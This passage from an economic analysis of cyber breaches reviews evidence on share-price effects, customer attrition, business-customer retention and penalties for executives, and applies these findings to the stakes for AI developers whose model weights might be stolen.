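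But the size of the premium is hard to believe. A business that pays its owners $100 million a year forever is worth $1.25 billion if they require a return of 8%, but only about $613 million if they require 16.3%. If cyber risk explained the whole gap, a highly exposed company could double its value by fixing its security. Share-price falls of about 1% after actual breaches don't suggest an effect that large. The disclosures may partly identify companies that did well for other reasons, although Florackis and colleagues checked that strong industries and heavy research spending did not explain the result.

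Whether the shares of more exposed companies earn higher or lower returns depends on how researchers measure exposure. Liu and Makridis, in *Do Financial Markets Understand Cybersecurity*, scanned companies' networks for openings, as a hacker would. Shares in the more exposed companies earned 0.33% a month less than others, or about 4% a year. One explanation is that investors read annual reports but don't scan networks, so they are surprised when weakly defended companies run into trouble.

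In *Disentangling the sources of cyber risk premia*, Maréchal and Monnet (2026) again used annual reports, from about 7,000 companies between 2007 and 2023. They found higher returns at exposed companies but could draw no conclusion from the SolarWinds attack. They also divided exposure into four types of attack and found that investors priced them as a single risk. If so, a company can't expect a higher share price for protecting against the most damaging type in particular.

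### When the business stops

A single price for cyber risk would hide how much the costs of different attacks vary. In Verizon's data, business interruption appeared in about 10% of claims but made up 22% of losses. The median interruption loss was about $90,000, compared with $22,000 for lawsuits and other external liabilities. The largest interruptions cost far more, including those at two British companies in 2025.

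The food and clothing retailer Marks and Spencer suffered a cyberattack in April and stopped taking online orders for about six weeks. In May it estimated that the disruption would cut its annual operating profit by around £300 million before insurance and other savings. That was about a third of the previous year's profit. It was also about 2% of revenue, which is five times Romanosky's figure for a typical incident. In November the company reported a half-year profit of £184 million before tax and one-off items, down from £413 million a year earlier. It separately listed a further £102 million of direct costs and received £100 million from insurers. The attackers had also taken customers' personal data, but the £300 million estimate was for lost trade and the cost of operating without its usual systems.

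The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover shut down its systems at the start of September after a cyber attack and began restarting production on 8 October. Its revenue for July to September fell by 24% from a year earlier, to £4.9 billion. A profit of £398 million before tax and exceptional items became a loss of £485 million, and the company reported another £196 million in exceptional costs from the attack. The five weeks without production did far more damage than those exceptional costs, but American tariffs and the planned end of older Jaguar models also contributed to the £883 million change in earnings.

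Copying model weights doesn't interrupt a developer's operations, so the theft may not reduce its revenue that quarter. Operating income likewise held up after the data breaches in the company accounts, and weight theft may cost the developer even less because stolen weights alone give it no customers to notify. Its operations would stop only if the intruders also disabled its systems or if it shut them down to search for the intruders.

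Four quarters is too short a period to show a slower loss, though. Revenue at the espionage victims Kao and Tadepalli studied fell over several years. A developer could lose business to a rival just as slowly, even if its accounts for the first year after the breach showed almost no cost.

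## Whether customers leave

Company accounts show how much a company sold but not which customers stayed. If sales fall after a breach, some customers may have left for good while others waited a few weeks before buying again. A company has much more reason to fear losing customers than delayed purchases, because each customer who leaves would have bought from it for years. Researchers can distinguish the two groups using surveys and customer records, which together suggest that people say they will leave far more often than they actually leave.

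### What customers say

SecurityWeek's *Data Breaches Can Lead to Customer Drop-Off, Survey Finds* describes the consultancy Javelin's survey of people whose information had been exposed in a breach. A third said they would shop elsewhere if their preferred retailer suffered a breach, and 30% of patients said they would find a new doctor or hospital.

Far fewer people report having left. In May and June 2015, Ablon, Heaton and colleagues surveyed 2,038 American adults from a nationally representative panel for RAND (*Consumer Attitudes Toward Data Breach Notifications and Loss of Personal Information*, 2016). Of these, 998 had at some point received a notice that a company might have lost their data. They asked these 998 people how the most recent breach had affected their "willingness to do business" with the organization responsible, and offered four answers.

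| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I stopped dealing with them altogether | 11% |
| I still deal with them, but give them less business | 23% |
| The breach did not affect how much business I give them | 65% |
| I give them more business | 1% |

The survey also asked whether they were satisfied with how the organization had handled the loss, and 77% said yes. Ablon and her co-authors call these people "highly satisfied", but the question allowed only yes or no, so it didn't measure how satisfied they were.

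About two-thirds of these customers put a dollar value on the displeasure and inconvenience the breach caused them, with a median of $500, and just under 6% of all respondents put it at $10,000 or more. Most of the customers kept buying anyway, so the company had little reason to take those losses into account.

The 11% is based on what people remembered. Someone who left over a breach is more likely to remember the notice than someone who threw it away, which would make the true share lower. But the organizations included employers and health insurers, which people can't easily leave, so the share may be higher for an ordinary shop. Among people who had lost credit card data, 37% had left or cut back, compared with 27% of those who had lost health information.

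Many victims never decide whether to leave because they don't know that a breach exposed their data. *Individuals' Reactions to Data Breaches* describes a survey that used a database of known breaches to show participants which ones had exposed their data. Participants had been unaware of about three-quarters of those breaches.

A more recent survey does not rely on memory. In *Reactions by Actual Data Breach Victims over Time*, Schlackl, Pethig and colleagues (2026) studied Facebook users in 2018, after news that the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on up to 87 million of them through a personality quiz. Facebook set up a page where users could check whether they were among the victims. The researchers surveyed 380 users before and after Facebook published the page, then compared how the attitudes of victims and other users had changed.

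Victims lost more trust in Facebook than other users did and became less inclined to keep using it, but the differences were small. The differences had disappeared among the 183 users who answered again six months later. The comparison can't detect a loss of trust shared by both groups, which could have happened because everyone could read about the scandal. People who had given up Facebook may also have been less likely to answer the last survey.

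### What customers do

Records of purchases and logins don't depend on what people remember or intend, but companies rarely share them. Of the 21 earlier studies that Schlackl and colleagues reviewed, only three followed the behaviour of known victims of a real breach.

Janakiraman, Lim and Rishika (2018), in *The effect of a data breach announcement on customer behavior*, studied individual customers' transactions at a retailer with several sales channels. They compared customers whose information was stolen with customers whose information was safe, before and after the announcement. The victims' spending fell significantly, and they moved some of their purchases to unaffected channels. Customers who had bought more from the retailer in the past cut back less. Schlackl and colleagues describe the changes in victims' behaviour as generally short-lived.

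If a customer switches from a retailer's breached website to its shop, the retailer still makes the sale. Part of the apparent loss of business on the breached channel therefore costs the company little.

The second concerned Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, whose users had unusually good reasons to leave when hackers exposed them. Because the breach was so widely known, Turjeman and Feinberg (2023), in *When the Data Are Out*, had no unaffected users for comparison. They instead matched people who had joined in a given period with people who had joined earlier, to account for how activity normally changes during a membership. After the announcement, users became less likely to search the site or send messages, and much more likely to delete their photos. By the third week, activity showed signs of returning to normal.

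Customers of a food delivery platform in India responded to a data breach mostly by changing how they paid. Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Transient Customer Response to Data Breaches of Their Information*, found that digital payments fell by 9% relative to cash immediately after the breach, but the gap closed within three months. The numbers of customers joining and leaving changed only weakly and briefly. Breaches at a bank and an online grocer had even smaller effects.

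Studies of whole companies' revenue give similar results. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, found no evidence that revenue fell after a large breach at an American retailer. The victims may still have spent less. If they account for a tenth of sales and cut their spending by 10%, total revenue falls by only 1%, which ordinary variation in sales can hide. Molitor, in *Customer responses and economic consequences of data breach announcements*, did find a fall in revenue, lasting about two months, after a breach in the hospitality industry that exposed more than 380 million customer records.

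These short effects are hard to reconcile with company accounts. Kamiya and colleagues estimated that annual sales growth was 3.2 percentage points lower after thefts of financial data. A two-month loss would have to average about 19% of sales in those months to lower a year's sales by 3.2%. Lending, Minnick and Schorno, who found lower share prices a year after a breach, also reported long-run falls in deposits at breached banks and in sales at other breached companies.

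One explanation is that breached companies were already heading for slower growth. Another is that customer records miss gradual losses, such as potential customers who chose a rival. The customer studies measure the response to a breach more directly, but each covers only one or a few companies. Their results make a large, lasting loss of existing customers unlikely after an ordinary breach of personal data.

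### Patients after hospital breaches

Hospitals hold sensitive records, and patients often have few other places to go. *The Market Effect of Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2015) compared breached hospitals with similar ones and found that outpatient visits and admissions were lower in the long run where breaches had exposed more records. The difference was significant only in areas where hospitals competed for patients.

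Paubox, a company that sells secure email to healthcare providers, describes a study of 12 California hospitals over three years in which a breach reduced visits by 4.65% on average. Visits fell more after severe breaches and less among patients whose health would suffer if they stayed away. Some of the patients who stayed away probably postponed care instead of going to another hospital, which would have cost the hospital revenue and put the patients' health at risk.

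Hospitals may also spend money to keep their patients after a breach. In *Understanding the Relationship Between Data Breaches and Hospital Advertising Expenditures* (2018), Choi and Johnson matched breached hospitals with similar ones between 2011 and 2014 and found that a breach was associated with 64% higher annual advertising spending. If advertising wins back patients who would otherwise leave, the number of visits understates what the breach cost. But a hospital trying to grow may both advertise more and hold more records to steal, so the breach may not explain the whole difference.

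### What happens to the brand

Customers may think less of a company after a breach without leaving it at once. In *Hacking Corporate Reputations*, Akey, Lewellen and colleagues (2024) used consumer surveys that score brands from 0 to 100 for regard and loyalty. In the two years after a breach, the average score was 2.59 points lower than at comparable companies, a fall of 5.6%. It was still lower over four years.

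A fall of 2.59 points is about a tenth of the standard deviation of the scores, so it would rarely turn a popular brand into an unpopular one. Akey and his co-authors did not measure how many customers left after a breach. They had such data only for a broader set of scandals, including pollution and mistreatment of workers. Slightly more customers left after those scandals.

Companies appear to spend money on repairing the damage. In the version of their study published in 2026, Akey and colleagues found that annual pay rose by up to $1,200 per worker after breaches of employee records, but not after breaches of customer records. At a company with 10,000 workers, that would be up to $12 million a year. Employees can ask for more money or take another job, which gives the company a reason to compensate them. Akey and colleagues found no rise in advertising, although Choi and Johnson did.

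Makridis (2021), in *Do data breaches damage reputation?*, studied 45 companies between 2002 and 2018 and found that a measure of the value of their reputation rose by 26% to 29% after an average breach. It fell only after the largest and most prominent breaches, by 5% to 9%. Both effects were concentrated in companies that sell to consumers.

The study measures reputation using an index of opinion among well-informed decision-makers, as Makridis explained in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, and compares each company with itself before and after the breach. The breaches themselves probably did not improve companies' reputations by a quarter. Press coverage may have made some names more familiar, or growing companies may have been gaining recognition anyway. With only 45 companies in the study, a few fast-growing ones could account for much of the rise. The decline after the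 largest breaches is easier to believe because it occurred despite any such upward trend, but that result also depends on very few cases.

### Business customers

Most of this evidence concerns shoppers, patients and users of free services. AI developers earn much of their revenue from businesses, which sign contracts, employ security staff and may ask a supplier for a full explanation of a breach. Software companies regularly report two main measures of how well they retain such customers. Gross retention is the share of last year's contract value that remains after subtracting the contracts of customers who left. Net retention also counts changes in what the remaining customers spend. If customers paid $100 million last year, those who accounted for $3 million of that left, and the rest increased their spending by $15 million, gross retention is 97% and net retention is 112%.

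SolarWinds is the most severe test, because its own updates carried the attackers' code into customers' networks. Many customers had bought its software outright and paid yearly for maintenance, which covered updates and support. According to the company's filings, the maintenance renewal rate fell from a little over 90% before the attack to the high 80s in 2021, then recovered to the mid-90s by 2023. The attack therefore cost SolarWinds perhaps 3% to 5% of the maintenance revenue due for renewal in the worst year. Total revenue was about $719 million in both 2021 and 2022. The share price had fallen by a much larger percentage, so investors probably feared a larger loss of customers than the one that followed.

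Okta manages logins for other companies, so an intruder in its systems may be able to get into theirs. In March 2022 it disclosed a breach that came through a customer support contractor, and in October 2023 it disclosed another that came through its support system. Its net retention fell from 124% in January 2022 to 120% a year later, 111% in January 2024 and 107% in January 2025.

That is a large decline, but the figures don't show how much the breaches contributed. Okta mainly blamed a weaker economy, saying customers were hiring fewer people and so needed fewer logins. Other business software companies reported falling net retention in the same period. Even at 107%, Okta's existing customers were paying it more in total than a year before.

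In July 2024 CrowdStrike, which sells security software, sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. This was not a breach, but customers could see exactly who was responsible and how it had harmed them, which is often unclear after a data theft. Even so, CrowdStrike's gross retention fell only from 98% in January 2024 to 97% a year later, and it was still 97% in late 2025.

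Net retention fell further over the first of those years, from 119% to 112%. CrowdStrike's subscriptions were worth about $3.4 billion a year in January 2024, so the one-point fall in gross retention represents about $34 million, and the seven-point fall in net retention about $240 million. The outage didn't cause all of the larger fall, since growth in spending per customer was already slowing. CrowdStrike also compensated customers with extra products and longer subscriptions, which probably persuaded some to stay and delayed some purchases. Still, a supplier can lose more from customers who stay but buy less than from customers who leave, and a renewal rate doesn't measure that loss.

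### Why customers stay and when they would go

Leaving is worthwhile only if the losses the customer expects to avoid exceed the cost of moving. Suppose a business thinks there is a 5% chance each year that a failure in its supplier's security will cost it $2 million, and a 3% chance with a rival. Moving would save it an expected $40,000 a year. If replacing the supplier costs $300,000 in staff time, testing and retraining, the move takes seven and a half years to pay for itself. If it costs $20,000, the move pays for itself in six months.

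The products that SolarWinds, Okta and CrowdStrike sell are hard to replace. A company may have CrowdStrike's software on thousands of computers, or have connected hundreds of applications to Okta. It must install the replacement, often while the old system is still running, and a mistake could lock out its employees. Contracts that last several years also discourage switching, because a customer who leaves early may have to pay two suppliers at once. Some customers who want to leave therefore wait until their contract is up for renewal, and by then they may no longer be worried.

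The saving in the example also disappears if the rival has the same 5% risk. A breach may lead customers to think worse of the whole industry, and they often have no way to compare suppliers. Okta's customers could move to Microsoft, but Microsoft disclosed breaches of its own in 2023 and 2024 that were attributed to states. Ablon and colleagues point out that someone who changes banks must give another company the same personal information without knowing whether it is any safer, which leaves that person's data in two places.

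Some services have no close substitute. A Facebook user who leaves, for example, loses contact with friends who stay. In an experiment with 653 participants who imagined a breach, Schlackl and colleagues found that those who could not easily leave came to view the platform more favourably, apparently to reconcile their opinion with staying. High satisfaction after a breach may therefore partly reflect a lack of alternatives.

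Customers should be most likely to leave when switching is easy and a rival looks clearly safer. The evidence fits this fairly well, since hospitals lost patients where they had competitors, and the retailer's customers moved to channels they thought were safe. Fear may matter more than anger. The Conversation's *Fear trumps anger when it comes to data breaches* describes research in which angry customers complained but fearful ones stayed away. A third of customers came back without changing their passwords, and more than half came back after making some changes, so at most about one in six did not return.

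Some customers of AI developers can switch suppliers more easily than customers of Okta or CrowdStrike can. A business that sends text to a model over the internet can often try a rival's model with small changes to its software, though switching is harder for a business that has built and tested complicated systems around one model. If a breach exposes confidential documents that businesses sent to the developer, those that can switch easily may leave. A theft of model weights alone would give them less reason to leave, because the model would still work as before and the thief would not have their documents.

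## What happens to chief executives and security officers

A breach can end an executive's career even if the company loses few customers and less than 1% of its share value. Because executives set the security budget, they may spend more to protect their own jobs than shareholders would choose. An executive can lose the job, lose some pay, or face a lawsuit or criminal charges.

### Losing the job

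The best evidence on dismissals concerns chief information officers, who run a company's computer systems. *The Impact of Information Security Breach Incidents on CIO Turnover* (Banker and Feng, 2019) covers 348 companies from *InformationWeek* magazine's annual lists of 500 leading users of technology between 2008 and 2016. A breach caused by a deficiency in the company's systems, such as out-of-date software, made the chief information officer 72% more likely to leave. Breaches caused by fraud or human error, such as a lost laptop, had no such effect.

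Banker and Feng report in a summary for the LSE's business blog that chief executives were more likely to leave after breaches caused by system deficiencies or human errors. Chief financial officers were no more likely to leave after any type of breach. Boards seem to punish executives for failures in the areas they manage.

The 72% is a relative increase, so most chief information officers could still keep their jobs after a breach of this kind. If boards forced out 10% of them in an ordinary year, they would force out about 17% after such a breach, or seven more in every 100.

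Chief information security officers, the executives directly responsible for security, leave their jobs so often that it is hard to tell which departures a breach caused. Surveys commonly put their average stay at two to four years. If the average is three years and the chance of leaving is the same every month, about 28 of the security officers at 100 breached companies would leave within a year even if no breach caused a departure.

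Some departures that look like punishment were planned in advance. SolarWinds named a new chief executive a few days before it disclosed its breach in December 2020, and his predecessor had announced months earlier that he would step down. A simple count of departures in the month after disclosure would include the predecessor.

Banker and Feng dealt with part of this problem by comparing breached companies with others and leaving out retirements, promotions, deaths and departures due to mergers. But companies often describe a dismissal as a retirement. Banker and Feng cite the 2017 departure of Equifax's chief information officer as a firing, although their rule would have excluded it because Equifax called it a retirement. On the other hand, the comparison may overstate the effect of breaches, since badly managed companies may both suffer more breaches and replace more executives.

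The evidence on chief executives conflicts. A study by Tosun examined 41 listed American companies that suffered breaches between 2004 and 2016. According to the business news site Verdict, their chief executives were no more likely to lose their jobs after an attack than at any other time. But 41 companies are too few to settle the question. If 10% of chief executives ordinarily leave each year, about four of the 41 would go. A 72% increase would raise that to about seven, but chance alone often moves the count by two in either direction.

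Replacing an executive may not improve security either. Say and Vasudeva (2020), in *Learning from Digital Failures*, followed 8,760 listed American companies from 2005 to 2016. Breaches made companies more likely to replace their chief technology officer, especially when earnings were better than in the past or better than competitors'. Replacing the officer had no significant effect on the likelihood of another breach, but selling unrelated subsidiaries reduced it. Say and Vasudeva regard the replacements as largely symbolic. The prospect of being replaced would still frighten a chief technology officer.

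Most security officers don't seem to expect dismissal after a breach. In an Osterman Research survey of more than 400 of them, described in CIO Africa's *7 security incidents that cost CISOs their jobs*, 6.8% in the United States and 10% in Britain believed they would lose their job. Just under 30% expected an official warning.

### Prominent departures

Target's chief executive, Gregg Steinhafel, stepped down in May 2014, less than five months after the company disclosed its breach. The board said he had held himself accountable for the breach and that it was the right time for new leadership. Target was also losing large sums on its expansion into Canada, which it abandoned the following year, so the breach may not have been the main reason he left. Target's chief information officer had resigned in March.

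Amy Pascal, co-chair of Sony Pictures, gave up her post in February 2015 after hackers published her private emails, which included racially insensitive jokes about President Obama's taste in films. The studio announced that she would start a production company with its backing, but a few days later she said publicly that she had been fired. The content of the emails probably hurt her more than the studio's security failure did, since security was not her main responsibility. The studio's chief executive, Michael Lynton, stayed until 2017.

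Richard Smith, the chief executive of Equifax, left on 26 September 2017, less than three weeks after the company announced its breach. Equifax called his departure a retirement, but the board reserved the right to treat it as a dismissal for cause after an internal review. He gave up his bonus for the year and kept a pension worth about $18 million. The chief information officer and the chief security officer had already left, and Equifax described their departures as retirements too.

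The South Korean retailer Coupang acted even faster. It confirmed on 29 November 2025 that personal data from 33.7 million accounts had leaked, and Park Dae-jun, who ran the Korean business, resigned on 10 December, the day after police raided its headquarters, as Fortune (2025) reported. He cited his responsibility for the breach and the company's response, according to The Star's *Coupang CEO resigns over data breach* (2025). Coupang's American parent replaced him with its general counsel, Harold Rogers.

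The parent's chief executive, its founder Bom Kim, controls more than 70% of its votes, so outside shareholders could not have removed him. He was still in charge in August 2026, when the company reported a record first-half operating loss of $798 million. *Coupang swings to record $798 mil. loss in 1st half* (Lee, 2026) attributes the loss to fines over the breach. Founders who control AI companies are similarly protected from removal.

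SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, replaced its chief executive, Ryu Young-sang, in October 2025, six months after hackers stole data on about 23 million subscribers. The change was part of its parent group's annual reshuffle, and Ryu moved to a senior post overseeing the group's work on AI. His successor was a former judge who had been in charge of corporate governance. The regulator had fined SK Telecom 134.8 billion won, then a record. In June 2026 it fined Coupang 624.68 billion won ($409 million).

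Two more South Korean chief executives gave up their posts after breaches that autumn. Kim Young-shub of the telecoms company KT decided not to seek another term, and Cho Jwa-jin of Lotte Card resigned, taking responsibility for the theft of customer data. With four such departures in about three months, the risk to a chief executive looks much higher in South Korea than in the American statistics, though these were among the country's largest breaches, and executives who kept their jobs after smaller ones attracted less attention.

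### Losing pay

An executive who keeps the job may still get a smaller bonus. Kamiya and colleagues found that after thefts of customers' financial data, chief executives' total pay did not change significantly compared with pay at similar companies, but their bonuses fell by 5.0 percentage points as a share of total pay. That is about $500,000 for someone earning $10 million.

Companies also shifted chief executives' pay from stock options towards restricted stock, which can't be sold until a set date or goal is reached. Options fell by 6.6 percentage points as a share of pay, and restricted stock rose by 10.4. An option's holder gains when the share price rises above a fixed level but loses nothing more once it falls below that level, whereas restricted stock loses value with every fall. The change therefore gives the chief executive less reason to take risks, even though it doesn't lower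 total pay.

Boards also became 19 percentage points more likely to monitor risks across the whole company. These results suggest that boards learned from the attack and adjusted the chief executive's incentives, rather than simply imposing a fine.

Tosun found that chief executives were more likely to get a pay rise over the five years after an attack, according to Verdict. Private Banker International reports that average pay fell by more than $2 million at companies that were not attacked. If so, much of the apparent advantage may come from whatever lowered pay at those companies. There is also evidence that companies cut chief executives' total pay after repeated breaches but raise other executives' pay, perhaps to encourage those executives to fix the problem.

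Some boards have announced explicit penalties. The Australian airline Qantas disclosed in July 2025 that hackers had taken data on what turned out to be 5.7 million customers. It cut its senior executives' annual bonuses by 15 percentage points, which cost the chief executive, Vanessa Hudson, A$250,000. Her total pay still rose from A$4.4 million the year before to A$6.3 million.

After the two state-attributed attacks on its email systems, Microsoft announced in 2024 that part of its top executives' pay would depend on security. From July of that year, security determined a third of the individual-performance portion of their cash bonuses. The chief executive, Satya Nadella, also asked the board to reduce his bonus, and he received $5.2 million instead of $10.7 million. But his total pay rose by 63% to $79.1 million, mostly because of share awards, so the cut was only about 6% of what he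 would otherwise have received.

Executives at Microsoft and Sony Pictures faced consequences even though governments had blamed foreign states for the attacks. An attack by a state therefore doesn't reliably protect executives, but two cases are too few to show whether it makes boards more lenient.

### Criminal charges and lawsuits

Joseph Sullivan became Uber's chief security officer in 2015, while the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, was investigating an earlier breach at the company. In October 2016 hackers found login keys in Uber's private code and downloaded the names and licence numbers of about 600,000 drivers. They also took personal details of 57 million customers, according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*.

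According to the appeals court's opinion, reprinted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), Uber then paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant to reward researchers who report security flaws. In return, they signed an agreement that described the theft as research and did not mention the download. Sullivan helped draft it and told the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, that the hackers had signed, but nobody told the FTC. A year later he told Kalanick's successor, Dara Khosrowshahi, that the hackers had downloaded nothing. When Khosrowshahi learned the truth, he fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach.

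A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision of a felony, which means concealing a serious crime committed by someone else. Prosecutors wanted 15 months in prison, but in May 2023 the judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 200 hours of community service and a $50,000 fine. The appeals court upheld the conviction, and on 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case (*Order List*, 2026).

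Sullivan argued that he had no personal duty to tell the FTC about the breach. The appeals court didn't need to decide this, because the jury must also have found that he caused Uber, which did have a duty, to stay silent. A security officer can therefore commit a crime by keeping the company silent, even when only the company has a legal duty to disclose. The charges concerned what Sullivan did after the second breach, not the security weakness behind it, even though hackers had found login keys in much the same way in 2014.

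The SEC's case against SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, came closer to punishing weak security. The agency sued in October 2023, alleging that both had misled investors about the risks before the attack and played down the attack afterward. According to Bloomberg Government's *SEC to Drop Controversial SolarWinds Cyberattack Lawsuit*, the SEC had never before brought such a suit against a computer security executive.

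The SEC also argued that SolarWinds' poor security violated the rule requiring listed companies to have adequate internal accounting controls. If this argument had succeeded, the SEC could have sued listed companies for weak security without proving that anyone had lied. In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer rejected this argument and most of the SEC's other claims, including the claim that the company's securities filings were false (Downes, Friedlander and Prager, 2024, *Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds*).

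One fraud claim survived, over a statement on SolarWinds' website describing its security practices. The judge ruled that the SEC had given enough detail to support its allegation that Brown knew the statement was false. The Stack's *Court sustains fraud charges against SolarWinds CISO over materially misleading security statement* reports that engineers, and at times Brown himself, had warned internally about the company's weaknesses.

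The parties told the court in July 2025 that they had reached a settlement in principle, according to McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025). On 20 November the SEC instead dropped the whole case and gave up the right to bring it again. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) describes the dismissal as an exercise of the agency's discretion that does not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. Brown paid no penalty, and no court decided whether the website statement was fraudulent.

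Security officers who hide a breach or knowingly publish false claims about security may face charges, but those who admit that their networks are badly defended have little to fear from either of the two precedents. But honest internal warnings can become evidence that an officer knew the public claims were false. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports that industry leaders feared the suit would discourage security officers from writing down the weaknesses they found.

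Regulators have occasionally held an executive responsible for the weak security itself. In 2023 the FTC finalized an order against the alcohol delivery company Drizly and its chief executive, James Cory Rellas, over a breach that exposed data on about 2.5 million people. The order requires Rellas to set up a security programme at any future company he leads that collects data on more than 25,000 people. It lasts ten years and carries no fine unless he violates it.

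Most cases against individuals concern conduct other than failing to prevent the breach. A judge sentenced Jun Ying, the chief information officer of one of Equifax's American businesses, to four months in prison for selling shares before the company announced its breach. Police treated Rogers, Coupang's interim chief executive, as a suspect in an investigation into whether the company had obstructed a government inquiry into its data breach, according to The Record's *Coupang CEO questioned by police investigating obstruction of probe into data breach*. In February 2026 they questioned him for 14 hours about allegedly false testimony to parliament, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Interim Coupang CEO Rogers undergoes 14-hour grilling over perjury allegations*.

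Parliament had also filed complaints against Rogers, Kim and five others for perjury or failing to appear at hearings (JoongAng Ilbo, *National Assembly files charges against 7 individuals including Coupang's Kim Beom-seok*). The privacy regulator said Coupang had deleted access logs and planned its own criminal complaint over the deletion (Lee, 2026, *Coupang's record privacy fine sparks proportionality debate, investment concerns*). It fined the company for its weak security.

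### Whether personal stakes make up for a light market penalty

Executives can fear a breach more than shareholders do because they have only one job, while shareholders can spread their money across many companies. Executives also pay for security mostly with other people's money. Suppose a $50 billion company can buy a security programme that lowers the chance of a breach by one percentage point. A breach would cost the company $500 million, or 1% of its value, and do $5 billion of harm in total. The chief executive owns 0.1% of the shares and would lose $20 million in future pay if dismissed. A breach raises the chance of dismissal by five percentage points.

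The programme saves shareholders an expected $5 million. It saves the chief executive $5,000 on their own shares and $10,000 in future pay. Because the chief executive bears only 0.1% of the programme's cost, they gain personally from buying it at any price below $15 million.

| Whose interest | Expected benefit | Highest price worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | $5 million | $5 million |
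| Chief executive | $15,000 | $15 million |
| Chief executive whose bonus also falls by 0.1% of the programme's cost | $15,000 | $7.5 million |
| The public | $50 million | $50 million |

In this example, fear of dismissal triples the amount the company is willing to spend, but the amount is still far less than the public would want. A small profit-related bonus removes most of the increase. A founder who can't be dismissed risks only the $5,000 share loss, so would make the same choice as the other shareholders.

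The incentive is also weaker because espionage often stays secret for years, and by the time it becomes public, the executives who saved money on security may have left. Security officers probably have more to lose relative to their pay than chief executives do, but they usually have to ask someone else for the budget.

One advantage of personal penalties over the share price is that they can reflect harm to outsiders. Customers, police and politicians put pressure on Coupang's executives because of how the breach had affected the public. But this works only when the public learns of the breach and is angry about it.

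Fear of dismissal also gives an executive a reason to hide a breach. Suppose the same chief executive discovers one that no outsider has noticed. Disclosing it would cost the executive an expected $1.5 million ($1 million in future pay and $500,000 on the shares). If the executive hides it and someone finds out, dismissal is certain and the total loss is $20.5 million. Hiding the breach has a lower expected cost than disclosing it if the chance of discovery is below about 7%.

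A criminal conviction that cost the executive another $20 million would lower that threshold to about 4%. But if boards were harsher and a disclosed breach raised the chance of dismissal by 25 percentage points instead of five, disclosure would cost the executive $5.5 million. Hiding the breach would then pay if the chance of discovery were below about 14%, even with the threat of conviction. Harsher boards would give executives more reason to prevent breaches, but also to conceal the ones that happen, as some companies already do.

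Uber's concealment failed after a new chief executive arrived who had little reason to protect his predecessor's secret. High executive turnover can therefore make concealment riskier, although a secret known to only a few people may survive several changes of leadership. A theft of model weights would probably be easier to hide than a ransomware attack, which customers soon notice.

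## Why the penalties are small

A large company that suffers a breach usually loses less than 1% of its market value and keeps most of its customers. If most breaches do little harm, that penalty is about right. If the harm falls mainly on outsiders, the penalty is too light and companies will spend too little on security. And if the harm to the company emerges slowly, the fall in its share price in the first week understates what shareholders lose.

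### Reputation and the victims of misconduct

A good reputation lets a company trade on better terms. Customers pay more and check less, suppliers deliver before they are paid, and lenders charge less interest. According to the theory of reputational penalties, a company loses these advantages when people learn that it has harmed those who deal with it. A factory that pollutes a river mostly harms people downstream who buy nothing from it. Its customers still get the same goods and have no selfish reason to leave, so the owners lose money from the pollution only through fines, lawsuits and clean-up orders.

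Accounting fraud harms investors, whose money the company needs. The American companies that Karpoff and colleagues studied lost an average of 38% of their market value when news of the fraud came out. Fines and settlements averaged only $23.5 million per company. For each dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar and another $3.08. Damage to its reputation accounted for $2.71 of the extra loss, and legal penalties accounted for $0.36. Reputational losses were larger at companies that relied more on implicit contracts, understandings that a court would find hard to enforce.

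*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, published by the asset manager Mirova, summarizes a study by Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) of 478 environmental violations between 1980 and 2000. Share prices fell by an average of 1.69% over two days when the first allegations appeared in the press. Among the 148 cases with penalty data, fines or damage awards averaged $13.2 million, and clean-up and compliance costs averaged $93.6 million. These costs were large enough to explain most of the loss to shareholders. When cases that first became public at settlement were excluded, reputation accounted for about a fifth of the loss, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A later replication with newer cases also found no significant reputational loss on average.

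Fraud and pollution differ in many ways besides their victims. The British cases that Armour and colleagues studied allow a closer comparison because the same regulators punished companies, mostly financial ones, both for harming their customers or investors and for harming other people. Shares fell by 2.62% when the victims were customers or investors and rose by 0.24% when they were other people.

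| Misconduct | Main victims | Average change in share value | Reputational loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting fraud | Investors | −38% | About two-thirds of the fall |
| British financial misconduct | Customers or investors | −2.62% | 2.31% of company value |
| British financial misconduct | People who don't deal with the company | +0.24% (not significant) | None detected |
| Environmental violations | The public | −1.69% at the first allegation | About a fifth of the fall (not significant) |

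The British result weakens under some checks but does not disappear. When Armour and colleagues controlled for company size, industry, the size of the fine and the financial crisis, the gap in reputational loss between the two groups shrank from 2.8 percentage points to 1.5 but remained significant. When they put back 40 cases with leaks or other complications, the fall after harm to customers or investors halved to 1.32%, and the estimate became much less precise. For the 14 cases with outside victims, the 95% confidence interval for the reputational effect runs from a loss of nearly 2% to a gain of nearly 3%.

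Share losses were no larger in cases where the misconduct had clearly been profitable. This supports the reputational explanation over the alternative that shares fell because a company had to give up a profitable abuse, such as selling unsuitable products.

These studies probably overstate the penalty for ordinary misconduct, because authorities tend to pursue the worst cases. Armour and colleagues note that Haslem, Hutton and Smith (2017) found smaller reputational losses in a broad sample of corporate lawsuits.

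### Who a breach harms

A breach of personal data harms customers or employees, so the theory predicts some reputational penalty. Armour and colleagues count failing to protect customers' confidential information as harm to customers. One of their cases is close to a security failure. In 2006 the regulator fined a subsidiary of the outsourcing company Capita £300,000 for weak anti-fraud controls over clients' identities and accounts.

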